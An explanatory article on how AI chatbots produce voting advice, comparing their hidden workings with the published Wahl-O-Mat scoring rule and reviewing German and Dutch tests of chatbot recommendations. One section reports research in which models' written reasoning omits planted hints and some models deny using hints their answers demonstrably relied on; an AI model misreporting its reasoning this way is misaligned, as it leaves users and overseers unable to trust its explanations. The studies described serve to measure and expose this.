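# Checking a chatbot's political advice: hidden training data and democratic judgement

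## How a chatbot's political answer is made, and which parts a voter can see

Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on large language models, programs that learn patterns from very large amounts of text and produce new text by predicting likely continuations. Voters have begun to ask these chatbots what a party wants to do about housing, whether a claim from a debate is true, and which party suits them. Several European countries already had voting advice applications for that last question, such as Germany's Wahl-O-Mat and the Dutch StemWijzer. These are questionnaires that use a fixed rule to compare a user's answers with recorded party positions.

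A chatbot's political answer comes from training data, later tuning, company instructions and web pages, and the voter sees little of this. When a user cannot find out what an answer is based on, this is usually called opacity. Verifiability means that someone other than the provider can check an answer's facts, sources, selection and method.

### How many voters ask

Estimates run from under 5% of adults to over 20%, largely because pollsters ask about different things.

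Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, surveyed 2,499 eligible British voters in the four days after the general election of July 2024. Of the 1,024 who used chatbots, 32% had used one to research current affairs or political issues in the run-up to the vote, or 13% of the whole sample. That 13% is best read as an upper limit ("up to 13% of eligible voters"), because it includes research on current affairs generally, and only 9% of respondents named chatbots as a source of political information. By 2026 that share was 20.3% in a differently drawn sample of 2,137 UK adults, surveyed by Yousefi, Tappin and Madsen in *How AI is shaping elections*, but only 4.5% had used AI to help decide whom to vote for. Just before the Scottish Parliament election of 2026, Luxton, Frelin and colleagues, in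 *From chatbots to the ballotbox*, found that 7% had done so, and 13% of people aged 16 to 24. In the United States, Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, found that 8% of adults were using chatbots to find information about that year's elections, a much broader purpose than deciding whom to vote for.

The higher American figure of 21% combines past and planned use. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports it as the share of adults who "have used or plan to use" AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue. It comes from a late September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. In the same poll, 10% had used or planned to use AI to decide whom to vote for.

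The Dutch figure covers only expected future use. AlgoSoc's *1 in 10 Dutch citizens are likely to ask AI* (2025) reports a survey in which a consortium of Dutch universities asked 1,220 people how likely they were to seek a chatbot's advice on candidates, parties or election issues. Of these, 10% thought it likely, 13% answered maybe and 77% thought it unlikely. Among those aged 18 to 34, 17.2% thought it likely. Among Yousefi and colleagues' British respondents, 14.1% were open to using AI to decide a vote, which is a weaker measure than being likely to do so.

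All of these questions probably understate exposure, because people also see AI text without opening a chatbot. In the same British sample, 24.6% got political information from AI summaries on search pages.

### One question from training to answer

Take a voter who types: "Which party should I vote for if I care most about rent?"

Work on the answer began long before the question. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a company has a model predict the next word across an enormous collection of text, and an algorithm nudges the model's parameters (billions of numbers) after each batch of predictions. Whatever the texts held about rent caps, landlords and particular parties leaves some trace in those numbers. One result is a party prior, meaning what a model already assumes about a party before it reads any supplied document. A large party whose housing policy filled newspapers for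 years will probably have a firmer prior than one founded last spring. For the leading commercial chatbots, neither voters nor outside researchers can inspect the full collection. The company holds the files, but its staff cannot read them all, and no ledger connects a given article to a given parameter. (Chinese state media offer a case, treated later, in which researchers could show that particular training texts shift political answers.)

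In post-training, the next stage, the company tunes the model with example answers and with ratings from people or other models. A rater might compare two drafts about rent, one that names a party and one that sets out what each party proposes. If raters mostly prefer the even-handed draft, the model shifts towards answers of that kind, including on questions no rater saw. The model's reluctance to pick a party comes largely from this stage, and users can easily overcome it. *‘Who should I vote for?’*, a New York Times report from July 2026 in The Philadelphia Inquirer, describes a Los Angeles voter named Mia Taylor who sent Claude a photograph of her ballot and asked whom to vote for. Claude didn't choose for her at first. After she asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic options, it eventually advised her to vote for Karen Bass as mayor.

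Companies publish their aims for this tuning. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said in a 2026 statement that it trains the model to treat "different political viewpoints with equal depth, engagement, and analytical rigor". Companies generally keep the ratings private, so outsiders can test whether answers meet the aim but cannot see how the ratings influenced them. Companies also cannot confidently predict how ratings on tax questions will affect a model's answers about rent.

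When a voter asks a chatbot a question, the model first receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from the company that might, for instance, forbid recommending a party. Some companies publish their system prompts, but ordinary users rarely see them. Researchers who reach a model through a developer interface usually write their own instructions, so what they test can differ from the product voters use. Even the company, which can read the whole prompt, has to run experiments to learn how a given sentence affects the model's answers.

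Some evidence suggests that a slanted system prompt may have little effect on users' beliefs. In a trial with 1,711 participants, Luettgau and colleagues gave GPT-4o hidden instructions either to back whatever the user already believed or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither version changed participants' belief in true and false statements more than ordinary GPT-4o did. However, the sessions were short, and the trial mainly measured agreement with statements on climate, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 rather than choice of party.

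Many chatbots then fetch documents, a step called retrieval. The product turns the question into a search, uses a ranking system to pick some pages, and adds passages from them to the prompt. The voter may see links, but she does not see the ranking rule or the pages that were not picked, and researchers mostly have to infer both from the results. Public descriptions of how pages are chosen can give very little detail. For example, the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* quotes the head of Perplexity, an AI search company, as giving priority to "reliable and reputable sources like news outlets". Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told the New York Times that current tools probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. In response, some campaigns now publish more material in formats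 that chatbots handle well, such as bullet points.

Retrieved pages also don't displace the party prior, meaning what the model learned about a party in training. Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, gave three current models passages on party positions from the 2025 German and Dutch elections, then removed the key passage, made it vague or added a contradictory one. Three smaller models judged whether each answer was faithful to the passage, free of slant and suitably certain. In the German results, the average score was 97% with clear evidence, 86% with the passage removed, 85% when it was vague and 80% when passages conflicted. The failures varied with the party's name and the language of the answer, which the researchers read as a sign of party priors. So if a manifesto is vague about rent, the model may well fill the gap from training. A company can log which pages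 its product fetched, but the log won't show how much of the answer came from them.

The prompt also includes the voter's earlier messages and, in some products, a stored summary of past chats. Someone who complained about her landlord an hour ago may be recommended a different party from someone who mentioned owning two flats. David Rand of Cornell University, who studies political persuasion by AI, told the same newspaper that AI tends to mirror users' biases and present candidates from the voter's perspective. The voter knows what she typed but may not know what the product stored, and she cannot tell which remark affected the answer. Outside researchers usually lack real users' histories. A company that has the history would need to rerun the question many times without the remark to find out whether it made a difference.

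Many times over, because of the last step. A model's output is a set of probabilities for the next word (strictly, the next token, a word or piece of one), and the program draws from them at random. Imagine that at the point where the party's name comes, the model gives Party A 0.55, Party B 0.35 and Party C 0.10. Of a hundred voters with identical prompts, about 55 would read "Party A" and 35 "Party B". One voter asking twice would get the same party both times with probability

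0.55² + 0.35² + 0.10² = 0.435,

so more often than not the second answer would differ from the first. A setting called temperature, *T*, sharpens or flattens the draw by raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling. At *T* = 0.5 the shares become roughly 70%, 28% and 2%. Peters and colleagues switched the randomness off and always took the likeliest word, which is sensible for a repeatable test but leaves out variation that a voter may meet. The voter sees one draw and no probabilities. Researchers can estimate the spread by asking repeatedly, while the company can compute the probabilities directly for any prompt it has kept.

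### Secrecy, expertise and tracing

These obstacles have different causes, so a remedy for one can leave the others in place. *How the machine 'thinks'* (Burrell, 2016) draws the classic distinction between three sources of opacity: deliberate secrecy, lack of technical knowledge, and the scale and mathematics of machine learning itself. The paper is about spam filters, credit scoring and similar systems and predates chatbots, but the distinction fits them well.

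Companies keep the pretraining collection, the ratings, some system prompts and the ranking of web pages secret. A company could publish these at any time, or a law could force it to. Most voters would still lack the technical knowledge to use them, since a list of several million web domains means little to someone choosing a party. That matters less because journalists, universities or rival parties could read the material for them, and voters don't personally audit the ballot count either.

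Even if the training data were published, experts would struggle to trace an answer to particular texts. To establish whether one newspaper's coverage of rent caps tipped the answer towards Party A, an engineer would ideally train the whole model again without that coverage and compare the two models' answers. For a large model, that is far too expensive to do for each question. Researchers have cheaper methods, but these only approximate the influence of training texts, and an answer may reflect slight influences from a vast number of texts, with no single text having a large effect.

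### What there is to check

Suppose the chatbot replies, "Party A fits you best. Its manifesto promises to cap rent rises at 2% a year, while Party B relies on building new homes."

The 2% cap is a stated fact, and the voter can confirm it without the company's help. The manifesto is the source, and she can check that it exists and contains the promise, though a correct citation doesn't establish that the model relied on it. Rikki Powers, a Baltimore voter in the New York Times report, did roughly this. Claude produced bullet points on each candidate, and Powers checked some of the links before filling in a ballot.

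Checking the links won't reveal what the reply left out. It might not mention, for example, that Party C would raise housing benefit or that Party A voted against a rent cap two years ago. To notice such omissions, a voter needs to know what all the parties have proposed and done, and people who ask a chatbot tend not to. A journalist or a party hurt by the omission is better placed to notice.

The reply also rests on a judgement that a cap is worth more to this voter than new construction. People who know housing policy disagree about this, and no document settles it. A stated rule for weighing policies would help, because a voter who disagreed with the rule could discount the advice. Wahl-O-Mat publishes its rule, but the chatbot has none to publish. Researchers can still test the weighing from outside by changing one thing at a time, as Peters and colleagues did when they replaced party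 names with neutral labels. Such tests can reveal a tendency across thousands of answers, but not the reason this voter got Party A.

### Asking the chatbot why

A voter can ask the chatbot why it recommended Party A. It might reply that rent matters most to the voter and that Party A promises to cap it. The model produces this reply the same way it produced the recommendation, by generating a likely continuation of the conversation so far, including its own advice. After a "why" question, a likely continuation is a plausible reason, but this process doesn't guarantee that the reason correctly describes the computation that led to the recommendation.

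Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This looks more promising, because text written before the answer could influence it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes two routes that information can take from the prompt to the answer. It can pass through the written reasoning, or it can go directly to the answer without the reasoning having any effect. The paper also describes the standard test for the direct route, in which an experimenter adds a misleading hint to the prompt. The test detects the direct route when the answer changes to match the hint but the written reasoning hardly changes and never mentions it.

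How often a model's reasoning acknowledges a hint seems to depend heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a test in which Cornish and Rogers gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. Its reasoning acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. The first figure alone would have made the reasoning look highly reliable.

Which text the user gets to read also matters. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the preliminary thinking of open-weight models (models whose learned parameters anyone can download) with their final answers. A keyword count found acknowledgement of planted hints in 87.5% of the thinking texts and 28.6% of the answers. Keywords are a crude measure, since a text can mention a hint that had no effect. Still, the gap suggests that a voter who reads only the answer will often miss influences that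 the thinking text mentions. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) also cites cases in which models denied there was any hint, in answers that demonstrably used it.

None of these experiments concerned the choice of a party, so applying their results here is a guess, though a fairly natural one, since the remark about the landlord an hour earlier works much like a planted hint. However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work in which written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task, as one would expect with a long calculation. Naming a party for a tenant is probably not such a task, since a model can do it without intermediate steps. The same overview also cites a finding that models often keep producing reasoning long after the answer is fixed.

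A voter who asks for reasons can still get more claims and sources to check, but this won't settle how the chatbot weighed them. Even a perfectly faithful chain of thought might show that the chatbot gave more weight to a rent cap than to new construction without showing which training texts or ratings led it to do so.

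## Germany's Wahl-O-Mat and Google's Gemini: a published and a hidden way of matching voters to parties

Germany's Wahl-O-Mat also has to weigh rent against immigration or tax, but anyone can look up its matching rule and recalculate the result. In November 2026, two political scientists applied a similar rule to 6,022 German voters and compared the results with Google Gemini's recommendations for the same people. The results matched for about two voters in three. Where they differed, Gemini recommended the far-right AfD (Alternative for Germany) much more often than the rule did.

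Voting advice applications originated in the Netherlands. According to Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, whose researchers help develop Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, an institute for political education in Amsterdam devised StemWijzer on paper in the 1980s, then moved it to floppy disks and, in 1998, to the web. Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education (bpb) launched the Wahl-O-Mat in 2002. People used the first edition 3.6 million times, by the bpb's count. *Assessing Political Bias in Large Language Models* (Rettenberger, Reischl and Schutera, 2024) reports over 21 million uses for the 2021 federal election.

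### How the Wahl-O-Mat is made

For each election, a group of about 10 to 25 young people, most of them still at school, in training or at university, meets for a weekend workshop with political scientists, educators, statisticians and journalists. They draft around 100 statements from the parties' election programmes, then cut them to about 80 using criteria such as clarity, political relevance and balance between the parties. The parties answer each statement with "agree", "neutral" or "disagree" and can add a short reason. Each party's leadership has to authorise its answers. A statistical procedure then removes statements that don't distinguish well enough between the parties, and the team chooses a final 38, spread evenly across topics. In 2025 these included continued military support for Ukraine and a minimum wage of 15 euros by 2026 (Dormuth, Franke and colleagues, 2025, *A Cautionary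 Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools*).

Users respond to the same 38 statements, or skip some, and can give double weight to the ones that matter most to them. They then get a ranked list of parties. For any statement, they can see where they and a party differ and read the party's reason. Since 2020, according to HHU, users have also been able to revise an answer or a weight afterwards and see how the ranking changes. This lets them find out which answers put a party at the top.

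### The scoring rule

The agency publishes the rule, with a complete worked example, in bpb's *Rechenmodell* (2022). For each statement, a party earns points according to how close its answer is to the user's:

| Party's answer compared with the user's | Normal | Double weight |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 2 | 4 |
| One step apart (one of them neutral) | 1 | 2 |
| Opposite answers | 0 | 0 |

Skipped statements don't count. The match is the party's total divided by the highest total any party could have reached with that user.

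In the agency's example, an invented user skips 2 of the 38 statements and gives double weight to 7, so the highest possible total is 29 × 2 + 7 × 4 = 86 points. Party 3 comes first with 54 points, or 62.8%, followed by Party 2 with 57.0%, Party 4 with 39.5% and Party 1 with 33.7%. The example lists every answer, so a reader can work out how much the double weights mattered. Without them, Party 3 would have 45 points out of 72, or 62.5%, and Party 2 would have 39, or 54.2%. The order would stay the same, so the double weights made little difference to this user's result.

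HHU describes the rule the other way round, with penalty points for disagreement, which makes it easier to see that the Wahl-O-Mat measures distance. If "disagree" is 0, "neutral" is 1 and "agree" is 2, the penalty on a statement is the gap between the user's number and the party's, doubled if the user gave the statement double weight. Party 3's penalties total 32, the difference between its 54 points and the maximum of 86. Political scientists call this kind of rule a proximity formula. It recommends the party whose positions are closest to the voter's, with each issue weighted by how much it matters to the voter.

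Other tools use finer scoring. Smartvote (2026), a Swiss application that also matches voters with individual candidates, codes answers from 0 to 100 and lets voters give each question double, normal or half weight. Wahl-O-Mat users cannot give a statement less weight, though they can skip it.

### Disputes over a published method

A published rule can still be a poor one, or at least not the only sensible one. Suppose a voter stands at 6 on two issues, each scored from 1 to 11. One party stands at 6 and 10, another at 9 and 8. Adding up the gaps, as the Wahl-O-Mat does, gives distances of 4 and 5, so the first party is the closer match. The straight-line distances, as on a map, are 4 and about 3.6, so the second party is closer. Neither method is mistaken, but adding up the gaps penalizes one large disagreement less than measuring in a straight line does.

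In *The design effects of voting advice applications*, Louwerse and Rosema (2014) took real users' answers to StemWijzer and recalculated the matches with other formulas. A majority of users would have received different advice under another spatial model (another way of representing agreement as distance). How often a given party came out on top also depended strongly on the method. They could show this because they had the answers, the party positions and the matching rule, and could change the rule while keeping the rest fixed.

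The best-known dispute about the Wahl-O-Mat concerned the display of results. Until 2019, users had to choose up to eight parties before they could see how well any party matched their views. Volt Deutschland, a small pro-European party, challenged this limit in court, and the Cologne Administrative Court ruled in its favour on 20 May 2019, six days before Germany voted in the European Parliament election. Bäcker (2020), in *Parteienrecht im Spiegel der Rechtsprechung*, a review of court rulings on political parties, explains that the court found the limit disadvantaged smaller and less familiar parties in practice, because users had to choose before seeing any matches. The court held that this at least indirectly violated the parties' constitutional right to equal opportunities, even though users could go back and select eight others. The same court had allowed the limit in 2011 and expressly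 changed its position in the 2019 ruling.

The agency had argued that it could not technically make the change in time. The court did not find this credible and was prepared to see the tool go offline for a while. The agency did switch it off, as the broadcaster DW reported at the time. The case ended in a settlement, after which the agency committed to the change. A month later, in bpb's *Auskunft nach dem Informationsfreiheitsgesetz (IFG)* (2019), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, the agency explained that by "technical" it had meant the educational concept more than the software. It wanted people to use the Wahl-O-Mat to learn about parties, not as a voting aid. Users can now select all the parties with one click.

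Volt could win this case partly because the limit was visible, so the party could point to it, explain whom it hurt and ask for a specific change. Outsiders can also examine the program. In another reply from June 2019, bpb granted a request for the source code and noted that it regularly publishes the code as a download.

Some choices remain matters of judgement however much the agency publishes. The biggest is probably which 38 statements to use. The team looks for statements that divide the parties, so an issue on which they all agree can't affect the result, even if the voter disagrees with all of them. According to a study by Robin Graichen, the Wahl-O-Mat places parties further apart than other methods do, a natural result of choosing statements that divide them. He found it a suitable source of information overall, but suggested letting parties, as well as voters, weight statements,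 since a party's central promise and its answer on a side issue currently count the same.

The rule also limits how strongly a voter can express a priority. The voter from the previous section cares most about rent. If one of the 38 statements concerns rent, and she answers them all and doubles only that one, it contributes at most 4 of 78 points, or about 5% of her result. A party could oppose her on rent and still come first. The formula also relies on positions that the parties supply themselves. A party might answer "neutral" to avoid losing voters, or agree to something it has voted against in parliament, and the formula would score either answer as given.

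### Gemini's advice to 6,022 voters

A chatbot might do better on some of these points. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, note that voters can tell a chatbot in their own words which issues matter to them, instead of working through a preset list. They also expect chatbots to reach people whom the older tools miss. Users of voting advice applications tend to be young, highly educated and very interested in politics, so they are often the people who need the least help, whereas chatbots are built into apps that millions already use. However, *Artificial intelligence and voting advice applications* (Gemenis, 2024), a review of how AI might be used to design and spread these tools, raises the concern that when AI takes part in the matching, it becomes hard to understand how a recommendation came about.

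Atkinson and Saproza, who work at LUISS University in Rome, decided to compare the recommendations themselves. They used the German Longitudinal Election Study, a survey conducted after the federal election of 2025. Respondents had placed themselves on scales from 1 to 11 for three issues:

- tax, from more social services and higher taxes (1) to lower taxes and fewer services (11)
- immigration, from making it easier (1) to restricting it (11)
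- climate, from putting climate protection first (1) to putting economic growth first (11).

The respondents had also rated how important each issue was to them from 1 to 5. Of the 7,337 respondents, the researchers kept the 6,022 who said they had voted. They gave Gemini 3 Flash these voters' positions and importance ratings, but withheld their age, education and the party each had chosen. They asked Gemini which party each respondent should support with the party vote (Germans also cast a separate vote for a local candidate), and told it to write one party name per person and nothing else.

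For comparison, the researchers calculated a recommendation with a proximity formula. They took the positions of seven parties from the 2024 Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which specialists on each country place its parties on scales that match the three issues. For each voter and party they computed

congruence = −Σ (weight × distance),

where the weight is the importance rating, the distance is the gap between voter and party on an issue, and the sum runs over the three issues. Perfect agreement gives 0, and the formula recommends the party whose score is closest to it.

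Imagine a voter at 5 on tax, 9 on immigration and 7 on climate, with weights of 2, 5 and 3. Party A stands at 4, 8 and 7, and party B at 3, 11 and 10. Then

A: −(2 × 1 + 5 × 1 + 3 × 0) = −7

B: −(2 × 2 + 5 × 2 + 3 × 3) = −23,

and the formula recommends A.

Gemini named the same party as the formula for just under 70% of respondents. Compared with the party each respondent had voted for, Gemini's choice was closer to their views on the three issues for just over half, the same party for just over a third, and more distant for about 12%. The average gain was 7.84 points of congruence, which is like moving about one and a half steps closer to one's party on an issue of the highest importance. This is a fairly good result for a general-purpose model not built for the task.

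The party totals look worse, with Gemini recommending the AfD to 29% of respondents and the formula recommending it to 19% or 20% (the paper gives both figures). Just under 15% had voted for it. The left-wing party Die Linke received under 2% of Gemini's recommendations and 5% of the formula's. Gemini also hardly ever named the BSW, a new party founded around the politician Sahra Wagenknecht. The totals were close for the larger parties of the centre (the Christian Democrats, the Social Democrats and the Greens).

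Most of the disagreements stayed within one political camp. The additional AfD recommendations went overwhelmingly to people whom the formula had matched with the Christian Democrats or the liberal FDP. Gemini mostly recommended the Social Democrats to people whom the formula had matched with Die Linke. The main exception was a sizeable group whom the formula had matched with the Social Democrats and Gemini matched with the Christian Democrats. So Gemini usually got the broad camp right. But a voter who wants tighter immigration rules and is deciding between the Christian Democrats and the AfD already knows the camp and needs help choosing between the two parties, which is where Gemini and the formula differed.

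Chance doesn't explain the pattern, because the party totals were practically identical when Atkinson and Saproza ran all 6,022 cases a second time. But 15% of individuals, roughly 900 people, got a different party the second time. The Wahl-O-Mat always gives the same result for the same answers.

### One party name, several possible causes

Suppose Gemini recommends party B to the voter in the example, although the formula clearly favours A. One possible reason is that it places A wrongly. If it silently puts A at 4 on immigration, when the experts put it at 8, the distance on that issue grows from 1 to 5. A's score becomes

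−(2 × 1 + 5 × 5 + 3 × 0) = −27,

and B wins with −23. The voter sees only "B". Had she seen the 4, she could have compared it with A's manifesto and noticed the mistake.

But Gemini might have placed both parties correctly and used a different rule. Under a directional rule, which some political scientists think better describes how people vote, a party's score depends on whether it takes the voter's side of an issue and how firmly. One simple version measures each position from the midpoint of the scale, here 6, and multiplies the voter's value by the party's on each issue. The voter then stands at −1, 3 and 1, party A at −2, 2 and 1, and party B at −3, 5 and 4. With the same weights, A scores 2 × 2 + 5 × 6 + 3 × 1 = 37, and B scores 2 × 3 + 5 × 15 + 3 × 4 = 93. The higher score wins under this rule, so Gemini would name B, the same one-word answer it would give if it had misplaced a party.

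Atkinson and Saproza consider several explanations for the AfD gap. Gemini may rate the Christian Democrats as more moderate on immigration than the experts do, which would push some voters who want less immigration towards the AfD. Or it may follow a directional rule or a "discounting" rule, both of which tend to favour parties with strong positions. Under discounting, voters assume that a party will achieve only part of what it promises, so they choose a more radical party to get a moderate result. The researchers also suggest that Gemini might replace the voter's importance ratings with issue weights learned in training. A party prior could also explain the gap, since the AfD may be more prominent in the training data after years of heavy coverage by journalists and scholars, while the names of Die Linke and the BSW probably appear less often.

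Finally, they suggest that some respondents may have hidden an AfD vote from the interviewers. This could explain part of the difference between Gemini's 29% and the reported 15%. It can't explain the difference between Gemini's result and the formula's, because both were based on the same issue answers and not on the reported vote.

Earlier tests of other models found a political leaning opposite to the one that would explain Gemini's advice. Dormuth and colleagues had ChatGPT and two DeepSeek models answer the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements for the 2025 election as if giving their own opinions, then applied the official scoring rule. On average, the answers matched the AfD's by 28% and Die Linke's by 76%. Rettenberger and colleagues had also found that an older set of open-weight models agreed least with the AfD. If Gemini leaned the same way and this had shaped its advice, we would expect it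 to recommend the AfD too rarely and Die Linke too often. The comparison is loose because these were different models, but it is a reason not to infer a chatbot's advice from the opinions it gives when asked.

The survey results can't distinguish between the remaining explanations, because each predicts more AfD recommendations and the output contains only party names. Researchers could narrow them down by replacing the party names with letters and supplying the expert positions, much as Peters and colleagues did with neutral labels. If the AfD gap disappeared, the cause would probably be how Gemini represents the parties. If it persisted, the cause would probably be how Gemini compares them. Researchers could also test invented voters. In the example, party A is closer to the voter on all three issues, so B can't win under a proximity formula, whatever the weights. If Gemini still chose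 B, different weights alone could not explain it.

Outsiders would still struggle to identify the cause from such experiments, because they have neither the training data nor the ratings used in post-training. Suppose the experiments showed that Gemini treats the Christian Democrats as more moderate on immigration than the experts surveyed in 2024 did. This might come from old newspaper articles, from the ratings or from a sensible reading of events since the survey.

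This leaves the parties in a much weaker position than Volt was in 2019. The BSW could show that Gemini rarely recommends it, but could not name the feature responsible or tell a court what Google should change. Atkinson and Saproza make a similar point about the benchmark: their formula also rests on debatable assumptions, but readers can see and criticise them.

### How much weight the study can bear

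Gemini picked a closer party for just over half of the voters, but the researchers measured closeness on the same three issues they had told it about. Someone who voted for the Social Democrats because of pensions counts as a gain if Gemini sent them to the Christian Democrats because of immigration. The proximity formula can't do worse than the voter's own choice on this measure, because it picks the closest party on these issues by definition. The figure therefore shows that Gemini can do the matching reasonably well, not that half of German voters chose the wrong party, and Atkinson and Saproza are clear that voters have many other reasons for their choice.

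The same problem affects one of their more hopeful findings. The predicted gain was 43% higher for people with the least interest in politics than for those with the most, and 32% higher for those with the least formal education than for those with the most. The researchers take this as a sign that chatbots could help the voters who know least about the parties. That is plausible, but less interested voters may more often decide on matters outside the three issues, such as a candidate or the price of food. Their predicted gain would then be large even if Gemini had corrected no mistake. A follow-up could test this by asking respondents where they think the parties stand.

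Not every departure from the formula counts against Gemini. Gemini and the formula disagreed for 32% of respondents, while a majority of StemWijzer users would have received different advice from another published formula. The two studies differ in country, parties and number of issues, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but 32% is not an alarming rate of disagreement between two ways of matching. The formula also gives an issue that a respondent rated "not important at all" a weight of 1, a fifth of the highest weight. An adviser who ignored such an issue would arguably serve that person better.

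The AfD gap is harder to dismiss because the differences run so strongly in one direction. But "bias" here means a departure from one particular formula. If Gemini follows something like a directional rule, its 29% would reflect a respectable theory of representation, not a preference for the AfD. The voter's complaint would then be that nobody told her which theory Gemini was using.

The set-up also differed greatly from ordinary use. To save time, the researchers uploaded respondents in batches of 20, and Gemini filled in a column of party names. Within a batch, one person's row might influence the answer for the next, and a second run with the same batches would not reveal this. (The description of the batches also contains an error. 354 files of 20 would hold 7,080 people, which matches neither the 6,022 voters nor the full survey.) A real user would more likely write a few sentences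 about her concerns, perhaps in an account with months of earlier chats, and would get reasons and caveats along with any party name, which might help her notice a wrong match.

Repeating the test with single users and more issues would be fairly easy, and the researchers suggest adding information about the voter and trying ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Until such tests are run, the AfD result applies only to Gemini 3 Flash with three issues and a bare table. The Dutch regulator's test, discussed next, covered several chatbots, but with another country's parties.

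## Tests of chatbot voting advice in the Netherlands, Hungary and the United States

Eight days before the Dutch general election of 29 October 2025, the data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warned voters not to ask chatbots which party to choose. It had described invented voters to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French chatbot Le Chat and asked for advice. According to its *AP warns* (2025), the top recommendation in over 56% of cases was either the far-right PVV of Geert Wilders or GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and social democrats. For one chatbot, the share was over 80%.

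### How the Dutch authority tested four chatbots

The authority built voter profiles from the statements in StemWijzer and a second Dutch voting advice application, Kieskompas, so that each profile fitted a particular party. It asked the chatbots for a top three and checked whether the advice matched that party. This design is in one respect cleaner than Atkinson and Saproza's test of Gemini, because a voter who gives a party's own answers has an obvious match. Atkinson and Saproza had to pick a formula to decide which party suited each German respondent.

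Published accounts disagree about the number of profiles. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien's *Fact check*, an article for Euronews, gives 200 for each party in parliament, while Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) gives 1,500 in all. Fifteen parties had seats, so 200 each would make 3,000. The figures would agree if the authority made 100 profiles per party from each tool and Al Jazeera counted only one tool's set, but that is a guess. The authority's later summary in *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2026) gives no number.

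The balance between parties matters more than the total. If every party had the same number of profiles, as the Euronews account implies, a perfect matcher would put one of the two favoured parties first in 2 of 15 cases, or about 13%. The chatbots did so more than four times as often. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the split at 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA.

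The liberal parties D66 and VVD, the Socialist Party and the Party for the Animals came first much less often. The farmers' party BBB, the Christian Democratic CDA, the Calvinist SGP and the left-leaning DENK hardly ever did, even when the input exactly matched their views. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens calls this a "vacuum cleaner effect", in which the chatbots sent most left-progressive profiles to GroenLinks-PvdA and most right-conservative ones to the PVV, and almost never recommended parties in the middle. D66 later won the election, and the CDA took 18 of the 150 seats.

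Joost van der Burgt, the authority's project manager, suggested to Euronews that a model picks a party that fits one end of the spectrum and "seems like a safe choice", and that it may fail to tell apart parties that agree on most issues. The PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA led the polls, so a model that relied on prominence would favour them. But prominence can't be the whole explanation, because the chatbots also recommended JA21 surprisingly often, even though it is a fairly young right-wing party with much less media coverage.

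A directional rule might excuse some of Gemini's advice in Germany, but it helps less here. Such a rule could count "agree" as 1, "neutral" as 0 and "disagree" as −1, multiply the voter's answer by the party's on each statement, and add up the results. A voter who gives exactly the CDA's answers then earns one point with the CDA for every statement on which it took a side. Another party can equal that total but can't beat it, whatever the weights, because no answer counts for more than 1. So on StemWijzer's three-way answers, a chatbot that sends this voter to the PVV has made a poor match under either rule. Kieskompas uses a five-point scale, on which a party with stronger answers than the CDA's could still score higher.

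The main figures count only the party ranked first, so they may somewhat understate how well the chatbot served a voter who read all three names. The profiles were also much more detailed than most real questions. Someone who writes two sentences about rent and asylum gives the chatbot less information, which might well make it favour the best-known parties even more.

### Skewed advice and untraceable advice

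The authority objected both to the skew and to the lack of any way to find its cause. It wrote in its 2026 report that it is impossible to establish why a voter gets a particular recommendation, because the chatbots and their models are not transparent. Voters, researchers and journalists can check the older tools.

A company could fix the skew without answering this objection. Even if next year's Gemini matched every test profile to the right party, voters still would not see which positions it had assigned to the parties, and the authority would know only that it had done well on the profiles tested. A public method can also treat parties unfairly, as the Wahl-O-Mat's eight-party limit did.

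The authority was a little generous to the older tools. It said in its press release that StemWijzer and Kieskompas don't give voting advice but show which parties best fit the user's preferences, based on a balanced analysis. In practice, many users will treat the top-ranked party as advice, and Louwerse and Rosema showed how much the ranking depends on the formula. The authority's better argument is that the tools' method is open, since Louwerse and Rosema could not have shown this otherwise.

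It asked companies to prevent people from using their chatbots for voting advice. It also argued that any AI system that gives such advice should meet the strict requirements the EU's AI Act sets for high-risk systems.

### AI-built voting aids in the municipal elections

By the municipal elections of 18 March 2026, people were building voting aids on top of general models, including keus.nl, which ran on Claude. In February, Dutch media reported that such tools were misleading voters in Gouda, Leiden and De Ronde Venen, and the regional broadcaster RTV Utrecht found one recommending parties that weren't standing. Mirjam Bikker, a member of parliament for the Christian party ChristenUnie, sent the interior minister, Pieter Heerma, questions about the tools.

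Heerma replied on 13 March, five days before the vote, in an exchange published as *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (Bikker and Heerma, 2026). He shared the concern but said no Dutch body had the power to act against an AI voting aid that failed to inform voters reliably, transparently and understandably. The government had so far kept out of voting aids to stay neutral in election debates, and the law that would set up Dutch supervision of the AI Act was still in preparation. He didn't know how many people had used the tools. He advised parties that found mistakes to contact the provider. By the time he replied, the maker of keus.nl had taken it offline.

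Local parties and reporters could catch these errors because anyone can look up the official list of candidates in Gouda. Finding the skew in October had required a regulator and a large set of invented voters. An AI voting aid that named only real parties but advised CDA supporters to vote for the PVV might well have run until election day without a complaint.

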